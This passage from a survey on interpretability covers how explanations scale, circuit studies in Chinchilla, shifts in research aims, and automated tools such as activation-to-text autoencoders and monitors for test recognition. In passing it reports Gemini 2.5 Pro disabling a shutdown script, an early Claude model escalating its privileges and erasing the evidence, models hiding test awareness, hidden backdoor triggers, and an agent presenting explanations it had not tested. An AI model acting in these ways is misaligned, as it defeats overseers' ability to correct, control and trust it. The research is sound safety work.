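How much detail a person needs about the feature definitions depends on the target behaviour. To find out whether Claude worked out "Austin" by way of Texas, a person only needs to know that some group of features encodes the state and that the answer changes with it, so the short explanation does require less detail. Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on untested inputs must examine the definitions, because a feature's unnoticed second meaning might determine the output.

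## What model size does to the aim of a complete explanation

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, needed 30 million features. Skeptics often say that interpretability doesn't scale to larger models, which can mean at least three things. A complete explanation, one that covers everything a model computes, may become too long for anyone to write or read. An explanation of a single behaviour, such as answering "Austin", may also get longer. Or researchers may explain a shrinking share of what models do.

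A larger model can have a longer complete explanation, and a smaller share of its behaviours explained, even if no single behaviour takes longer to explain. Suppose a model has 10,000 behaviours and researchers have explained 1,000 of them in a page each. Its successor has 100,000 behaviours, each of which still takes a page. The complete explanation is now up to ten times as long, and if researchers have still explained only 1,000 behaviours, the share explained has fallen from 10% to 1%. Real models don't come with a list of separate behaviours, so any such share depends on how someone counts them. Barez and colleagues are mostly worried about this share when they warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

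### Counting neurons and pairs of neurons

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as having 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and each head passes on 128 numbers. The heads in a layer therefore pass on 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers in total, which is normally also the width of the residual stream in models of this design. MLP blocks of that period usually had four neurons for every number in the stream, which would give 32,768 neurons per layer and about 2.6 million in the whole model. This estimate is consistent with Chinchilla's size, since 80 layers with these dimensions would hold about 64 billion weights.

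Neurons also interact. If we ignore the rescaling step, an earlier neuron's direct influence on a later one at the same token position depends on a single number, which we can calculate from the pattern the first neuron writes to the stream and the pattern the second reads. Neurons in the same layer can't influence each other this way, but they make up only about one pair in 80.

| | Chinchilla | A model twice as deep and twice as wide |
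|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.6 million | 10.5 million |
| Weights | 70 billion | 560 billion |
| Pairs of neurons | 3.4 trillion | 55 trillion |

Checking every pair of neurons in Chinchilla at one pair per second would take about 100,000 years. A list of all the pairs would also be about fifty times as long as the list of weights it was supposed to explain, and this ratio increases as models grow. A complete explanation is therefore worth having only if it describes regularities that cover many neurons.

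Nobody knows how short such regularities could make a complete explanation, because nobody has one for any large model. The little evidence available suggests it would be long. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind noticed that larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones missed and left in their reconstruction errors. The team's general impression is that networks have some clear structure behind the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also help performance. A complete explanation would have to include those rules too.

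An explanation of one behaviour can skip most of this, partly because it only has to explain why the model did one thing rather than another. If someone asks why Chinchilla answered B rather than A, C or D, anything that raises the scores of all four letters equally is irrelevant. Lieberum and colleagues therefore measured a component's net effect as what it adds to the correct letter's score minus the average of what it adds to all four. A head that adds 3 to every letter has a net effect of 0, however important it is for making the model answer with a letter at all. If B is correct, a head that adds 3 only to B has a net effect of 3 − 0.75 = 2.25.

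### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether methods for tracing circuits, which had mostly been used on models like the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, would work on a model some 600 times larger. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from biology to accounting. To do well, a model must know which answer is right and also produce the letter next to it. The 70-billion-weight Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, about as good as guessing, though it reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. A separate test that required no knowledge confirmed that only the large model could match an answer to its letter. One reason to study large models directly is that researchers can't find the mechanism behind an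 ability in a small model that lacks it.

The researchers studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer. Since the final scores are a sum of contributions from every head and MLP block, they could measure each direct contribution without running the model separately for each component. On 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla is strong, 45 components (32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 45 with activity from a question that had a different right letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

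Some of the heads had a function that was easy to describe. These "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that letter into the output. Because they attend to the label and not to the answer's text, they must get the information about which answer is right from elsewhere. Earlier heads supply much of it by moving it from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.

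Lieberum and colleagues then studied what information the correct-letter heads use. A head compares a query from the end of the prompt with a key at each label. Each query or key is a list of 128 numbers, but reducing it to three numbers worked just as well on ordinary questions. In those three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The natural guess was that the three numbers encode a position in a list, such as "second item", whatever its label.

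The guess held up when the researchers changed the punctuation between answers or removed the opening sentence of the prompt. It did much worse when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. The three-number version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so what it encoded was partly general and partly specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model itself did badly and these heads hardly seemed to contribute. The researchers summarised the heads in a few lines of code, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right and that the inaccuracies would probably matter for odd labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

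This evidence was encouraging about locating parts in a large model, but much less encouraging about saying what the parts do. The figure of 45 also understates how much there is to explain, because thirteen of the components are whole MLP blocks, which together contain more than 400,000 neurons by the estimate above. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that treating a block as one part hides which neurons are active. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall, though later layers may have compensated for the change.

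### Circuits in large models since 2023

The later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the MLP blocks into features with recognisable meanings, which the Chinchilla study never attempted. But it held attention patterns fixed, so it did not show how the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question, the step that the correct-letter heads perform in Chinchilla. Anthropic's later work on explaining attention combines the two kinds of analysis.

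Researchers have also begun to study neurons in larger models. Tigges and colleagues traced the neighbours of individual neurons in a model with 35 billion weights, and Cammarata reports similarly readable neurons in models with trillions of weights. These results suggest that the individual parts of a larger model need not be harder to describe, though there are more of them.

How a model is trained may affect the length of a single explanation as much as its size does. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The older one, from 2022, explains how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences about two named people. It includes more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. The newer one needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes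 that the comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao and colleagues trained new models to have sparse, readable circuits instead of interpreting an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models.

Some behaviours could have a shorter explanation in a larger model, if it has learned a rule where a smaller one memorised cases. But the behaviours people worry about have become longer. An explanation of "Austin" covers one token, whereas a model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, read the results of its actions and change its plan before it does anything alarming. Nanda's team reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models, but also with complex environments, agentic behaviour and long written reasoning, which are not matters of size.

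### Finding a circuit can be harder than describing it

Even if a small circuit exists, researchers have to find it. Chinchilla has 5,200 components if each attention head and each MLP block counts as one, so there are 2⁵²⁰⁰ sets of components that might form the circuit. Nobody could try them all, and there is a general reason to doubt that any efficient method always finds the smallest circuit.

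The reason comes from satisfiability, a famous problem in computer science. The problem starts with a formula that joins on-off switches with "and", "or" and "not", and asks whether any setting of the switches makes the formula true. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and no known method is fast for every formula. Most computer scientists think none exists. A formula is easy to turn into a neural network, however. If a and b are 0 or 1, then

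a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

NOT a = ReLU(1 − a)

and "a or b" is the same as "not (not a and not b)". A chain of such neurons outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose someone wants the smallest circuit that matches this network on every input, where deleting a neuron sets it to 0. If no setting makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, so a circuit with no neurons matches it. If some setting makes the formula true, the empty circuit gives the wrong output for that setting. A method that could always find the smallest circuit quickly would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

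Narrowing the scope to realistic inputs doesn't necessarily help. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use the same translation from formulas to networks. They consider questions about a model together with a second program that decides which inputs count as realistic, and prove that a wide range of these questions remain in the same class of difficulty if either the model or the program is an MLP. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding circuits. They found many versions of it intractable for MLPs, even when an approximate answer would do, and some more modest versions tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their paper in its work on finding circuits with provable guarantees.

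A modest version could be tractable. For a single prompt, a researcher can delete Chinchilla's components one at a time, restoring any whose deletion changes the answer, and repeat until no more can be deleted. This takes at most 5,200² runs, or about 27 million, which is a lot but far fewer than 2⁵²⁰⁰. In the resulting circuit, every component is necessary given the others. A smaller circuit may still exist, and the result can depend on the order of deletion. For example, if either of two heads can compensate for the loss of the other, the procedure may delete whichever it tries first and keep the other.

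These proofs are about the worst case, and their hard networks have arbitrary formulas built into them. Gradient descent, by contrast, has to reach a network through small improvements, which probably favours parts that are useful separately, and Lieberum and colleagues found their 45 components with a simple ranking. So the proofs don't show that circuits in language models are hard to find, only that a method's success on some networks doesn't guarantee success on the next. Nobody has proved that training avoids the hard cases, and someone could also build one in on purpose, for example by making a model misbehave only when the prompt contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

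### DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal. According to Rob Wiblin's notes on a July 2025 interview, Nanda already had a more modest hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods to fill the gaps.

The team gave three main reasons for changing course: more capable models had made it possible to study new questions, ambitious work by the team and others had made disappointing progress, and existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now mattered. The team now starts by choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem whose solution would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. It then tries the simplest method first.

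Its own example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, so tracing a circuit would have added little to the explanation.

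Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction. A complete account had proved difficult, and developers needed to understand past misbehaviour, catch new misbehaviour during training and use, and anticipate how training would shape later models. Models were also doing more reasoning without writing it out, which made tools for reading their activations more urgent.

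Both teams were deciding how to spend limited time, and neither has shown that a complete explanation is impossible. Nanda's team says that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and that it should continue as one bet among many. But these are two of the best-equipped groups in the field, and they had tried, so their change of mind is decent evidence that complete explanations of the largest models are not close.

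### The case for continuing

The most ambitious reply comes from ARC, a nonprofit, though it has not yet explained a network with 432 parameters. Paul Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026 and explains why in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a model does well in training, use them to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and then train the model against any bad behavior it predicts. For example, if a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, an explanation of its accuracy should show that the accuracy depends on that belief.

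One of two bets Christiano describes is that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep drifting to one side of the table, physicists expect to find out why, and they nearly always do. A language model's success rate on randomly generated maths problems is also a regularity, but so far people can only measure it by running the model. Christiano thinks the two cases differ only in degree, and that an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters exists in principle.

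The other bet is that explaining a regularity is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent finds behaviours too complicated for people to design, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find their explanations. If the compute needed to explain a model grows roughly in step with the compute needed to train it, a larger model needs a larger search but not a new idea. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still thinks the project is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few other projects would help then. If ARC is wrong, it could find out within 6 to 12 months.

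There is little evidence for the second bet. Christiano points out that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. But people tend to notice simple patterns, and those may be unusually easy to explain. ARC's trouble with tiny networks also counts against the bet, though so far people have done much of that work by hand.

Gao also defends full understanding, but wants people to be the ones who understand. Gao compares shallow methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works can also better predict when it will stop working. Gao thinks the field can measure its progress because every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest available tests, which leaves plenty of room for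 improvement.

One reader of Gao's essay asked what full understanding would mean for a large model. If it means that a person could answer any question about the model, it is impossible, because models absorb much of the world's detail and nobody could hold it all in mind. If it means that a person could look up whatever a particular question requires, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. If it only means getting more reliable answers than simpler methods give, it seems similar to what Nanda's team does. Another reader, a mathematician, wondered whether researchers might explain a model on each small region of its inputs without finding one explanation that holds for all of them.

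Having to check everything else in the model is the serious difficulty, as it was for guarantees about untested inputs, but answering most questions doesn't require that much certainty. An investigator asking why a model refunded a customer can accept a small chance that an unexamined neuron also contributed.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change. Ngo thinks that choosing research by its expected impact, and by whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Ngo also sees a precedent in AI, where early researchers tried to understand thinking, but the field later set that aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. Ngo admits that such examples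 are easy to find in hindsight, and considers Nanda's team more principled than much of the AI safety research to which the same objection applies.

Nanda's team accepts that the greatest discoveries may come from undirected work, but argues that researchers enjoy such work and will probably do too much of it anyway. It adds that a time limit of about two weeks is only a point at which to decide whether to continue. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to discover it.

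Ngo's objection is stronger against choosing every project by a test fixed in advance than against using a test at the end. Lindsey's team says it explores interesting questions freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, and it managed to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. But that work took far less than ten years, so it is little evidence about the slow, deep discoveries Ngo has in mind.

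### Higher stakes and unwritten reasoning

These changes of aim might seem badly timed. As models become more capable, their mistakes can do more harm and they do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people arguably need more mechanistic detail than before.

Higher stakes do raise the requirement for some questions. If a model behaves well in N independent tests, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/N, so three thousand clean tests support a limit of one failure in a thousand. If the model gets powers that would make a failure a million times as harmful, a comparable limit would be one in a billion, which would take three billion clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a model that recognises tests. At some point testing can't provide the necessary confidence, and evidence about the mechanism is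 one of the few things that might.

The evidence has to cover more, but it doesn't necessarily have to be fine-grained. A developer can instead lower the stakes by limiting what the model can do or having someone approve its riskier actions. The argument shows that more detail would be valuable, but not that researchers can get it. If a reliable explanation isn't available, perhaps nobody should give the model those powers yet.

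When a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, the evidence of that reasoning is in its activations rather than in text that anyone can read. An investigator who could once have read that a model suspected it was being tested must now look for that suspicion inside the network. The search can be quite coarse when it is for a single concept, as it was with Sonnet 4.5.

An explanation needs even more mechanistic detail when the missing text contained an argument rather than a single idea. If a model used to write out six steps and now does them all internally, a researcher who wants to know how it reached its conclusion has to find six intermediate results and show that each depends on the one before. The explanation of that one behaviour gets longer even if the model is no larger.

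## Whether automated analysis lowers the requirement or only its cost

It takes a person a long time to find six unwritten steps in a model's reasoning and show that each depends on the one before. Researchers increasingly give this work to other AI models, which can label a neuron, run experiments on a circuit or describe an activation in plain English. This practice, called automated interpretability, saves labour. Whether it also changes how much mechanistic detail an explanation needs depends partly on how reliable the results are.

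### Labelling neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 writes each label after reading some text along with the neuron's activation at each token, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The label's score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if the label doesn't help.

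Suppose a neuron has the activations in the first row below. The label "ships" scores higher than "proper names" because "proper names" wrongly predicts a strong response to "Newfoundland".

| | The | Titanic | sank | near | Newfoundland | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "ships" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from "proper names" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

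According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Even a high score shows only that the label predicts when a neuron is active. It doesn't show what effect the neuron has. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

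*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same labels. The first required a neuron to respond to every text that mentioned the concept in its label and to no other text. The second used interventions to test whether the neuron carried the concept to later parts of the network. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that their labels implied.

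Newer systems test a label before accepting it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes 12 passages that should activate a feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that should not. The system then measures the feature's activations and revises the label where its predictions failed. One feature was first labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it mainly responded to informal French. The system can also report that no single label fits, as it did for a feature that responded to both computer code and medical terms.

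A revised label beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the revisions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because up to four revised labels were compared with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more persuasive, because the original label had missed the main thing that activated the feature.

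### Agents that explain circuits

Labelling neurons one at a time doesn't show how they work together. To find that out, researchers have tried using agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments and decide what to do next.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 analyse the parts of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent could inspect attention patterns, see which words an activation made more likely, and replace an activation with one from another prompt. For each part, it proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, wrote new prompts to test them, and used about 14 tool calls on average before answering. Claude then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

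The matches were fairly good but rarely perfect. A simpler system that showed Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer straight away did about as well.

Agreement with published work turned out to be a poor test of discovery. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit that completes sentences about two named people, it listed individual attention heads and their functions from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall some of the published findings. On another task, Claude seemed unable to recall the paper but could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

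To see whether the agent was using its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent did nearly as well as before until the noise level α passed 0.7, and then did much worse. An agent that relied only on memory would not have got worse, so it must have used the evidence. Its success at lower noise levels could have come either from memory or from spotting the real pattern through the noise.

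The published explanations also contain mistakes. An earlier paper had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the earlier paper.

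They therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads in the same group should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for GPT-2's circuit for two names scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The test is a useful check on the grouping, but heads can be grouped correctly and still be described incorrectly.

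Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers built from short programs, so they knew each part's function in advance. Their agent observes a part, hypothesizes its role and tests the hypothesis with an intervention, with up to three hypotheses allowed. They ran it with four language models on 163 parts.

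| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right role out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Identified what the whole circuit does | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that always picked the most common role would have been right 44% of the time, so the scores in the first row are respectable but not high. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less likely to settle the question.

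The ranking changed on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues gave the agents ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and the other two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong. Gemini often assumed that an activation correlated with the answer had produced it.

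The researchers also gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified what the circuit did as often as their own system, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and inferred the task from a few example inputs and outputs. The final explanations alone did not show which ones were based on an experiment. Newer models may be better at guessing as well as at writing tests, so an agent's record of its experiments is as important as its conclusion.

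### Turning activations into words

Another kind of automation interprets a single activation without tracing a circuit. Karvonen and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models, called oracles, that answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. In the usual arrangement, described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers copy the model they want to study, insert the original's activations at reserved places in the copy's prompt, and train the copy to answer questions about them. They can then ask, for instance, whether the original represents its situation as a test. The 2026 paper also warns that a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle has not learned to put it into words.

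*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers are ordinary sentences that don't indicate how certain it is. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if most samples agree on it, though this can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. On one query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle's explanation of the model's answer was an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

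Their own method, the natural-language autoencoder, does without questions. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate estimates, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

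1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. To get the verbaliser to write in ordinary English, the researchers first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage.

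The Jacobian lens produces single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix J for each layer. Roughly,

word scores = U · J · h

where U is the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into scores for words. If raising the first number in an activation by 0.1 typically raises the score for "Texas" by 0.3, then each unit of that number adds 3 to the score for "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's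 reasoning.

Because the lens is a fixed multiplication, it can't invent an explanation as a language model can. But a person still has to interpret the list of words it produces, and an average over many texts may not describe an activation's effect in the particular text being studied.

### True, false and unsupported statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the words about rabbits in the text with words about mice, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but this is still good evidence that the text reflected something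 that influenced the rhyme. But the same texts also quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

False statements like these are common. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the theme of a passage were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about people or other named things and 24% for claims about details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the autoencoders' claims. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

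The explanations are still informative. A second language model given only an explanation could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the explanations became more informative and less accurate at the same time.

This can happen because a text may identify an activation without describing it correctly, as Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). If a witness always calls red cars blue and blue cars red, a listener who knows the habit can still find the right car. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an extreme case, in which researchers started one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions and another on normal ones. After training, the first explained 68% of the variance and the second 70%, but 99.3% of the first one's claims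 were implausible. The first may have done nearly as well partly because its texts still quoted the last word of each passage correctly, which is especially useful for reconstruction. These autoencoders were for a fairly small model, and the normal one was much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

The judges compared the claims with the passage, not with the activation, so the error rates don't show how often the texts misdescribe the activation. If a model wrongly represents a user as Russian, a correct report of that representation counts as unsupported. Researchers most want to read claims about things the passage doesn't state, and those claims are the hardest to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, instead of giving the whole text one reconstruction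 score.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the autoencoders' texts by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the reward throughout training, the texts became vague and heavily hedged. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check, so it may do little for claims about the model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for general themes, trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, and test important conclusions by other methods.

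### Twenty labels at 95%

Errors matter more when an explanation has many parts. Suppose that each label in a circuit is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the circuit needs 20 labels. The chance that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. At 79%, the best rate for choosing roles in Khan and colleagues' test, all 20 would be right less than 1% of the time.

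Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If one language model writes all the labels, a single misinterpretation could make several of them wrong. The chance that every label is correct is therefore higher than 36%, although it can't exceed 95%. Errors are also harder to find, because checking the labels with the same model may repeat the misinterpretation.

A circuit explanation can also be correct despite a few imprecise labels, as with the "Texas" group, which included a feature for Texan law. If testing labels with interventions exposes nine out of ten wrong ones and someone corrects them, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and all 20 labels are right about 90% of the time. It is therefore worth using a large share of the labour that automation saves to check labels.

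Monitoring has a different problem, because one false alarm may flag a whole conversation. To look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation suggested that the model had recognised one. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned testing, this rule would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 sets of test scenarios, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test.

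### What a short summary changes

Automation arguably lowers the requirement because a person no longer has to read the details. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, which let them solve the problem without tracing a circuit.

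But the question was why training had produced the behaviour, and an adequate answer needed the data responsible, not a circuit. The researchers found that data and could read it, and automation only helped them find it sooner. If they had asked how the model chose which language to write in, the same summary would have left out most of the answer.

A shorter explanation also doesn't mean that less detail has to be correct. Someone who reads "the model worked out the state and then its capital" relies on the claim that the second step uses the first. A person or an agent must have tested that claim by experiment, even if the reader skips the experiment.

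The opposite view is that automation raises the requirement, because the summary itself needs checking. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a version of this argument about deception probes, claiming that they only "defer the cost of mechanistic understanding from application to validation". Something like this happened in one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases. They gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer. To confirm this, the researchers traced an attribution graph, which is the kind of evidence they would have needed without those texts.

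Checking a summary doesn't always require more detail about the model, however. A doctor who takes a temperature needs to know that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't need to know any more about the patient. Similarly, a measured error rate on similar cases may be enough to act on a monitor's warning. Nobody has such an error rate for the claims that activation-to-text methods make about a model's unspoken thoughts. Until someone does, checking an important claim will often still require interventions.

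The view that automation leaves the requirement unchanged fits these cases best. Which causes matter still depends on the question being asked, while automation changes who looks for them and how long the search takes. A tool can miss an important cause or list a thousand irrelevant features without changing what the explanation needs to include.

Faster analysis can still change which questions people ask. When explaining an incident takes months, a company may reasonably settle for knowing that it was rare. That is harder to justify if an agent can produce a tested explanation overnight. People could then reasonably demand more detail in practice, even though answering each question requires no more than before.

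### Who has to understand the explanation

Automation can also produce explanations that no one has read. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people will use them for.

Some decisions need an explanation that a person can follow. Bazzani and Mossing recount that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain higher access privileges than it should have had, then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone deciding what to do about such a model has to judge whether it was hiding something or tidying up, and should be able to question the evidence for each reading. For that, they need a short account of the deciding factors and the experiments behind them, rather than a list of every neuron involved.

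An explanation that exists only in a machine can be enough for routine monitoring, where the operator mainly wants to know how often the alarms are right. But a verbaliser made from a copy of the model may share the model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to put into words even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sampling tokens instead can miss things. In a test involving blackmail, a sample of 50 tokens revealed the model's suspicion less often than the model's own output stated it openly.

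People can rely on a machine's explanation without trusting the machine that wrote it if a small trusted program can check the explanation. In a compact proof, for example, the explanation may be too long for anyone to read, but a simple program can check each step. A person then needs to trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked. So far this works only for small networks and simple statements. "This network is right at least 70% of the time" is easy to state exactly, but nobody knows how to write "this model does not deceive its users" in a form that a program could check.

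### The value of a partial reading

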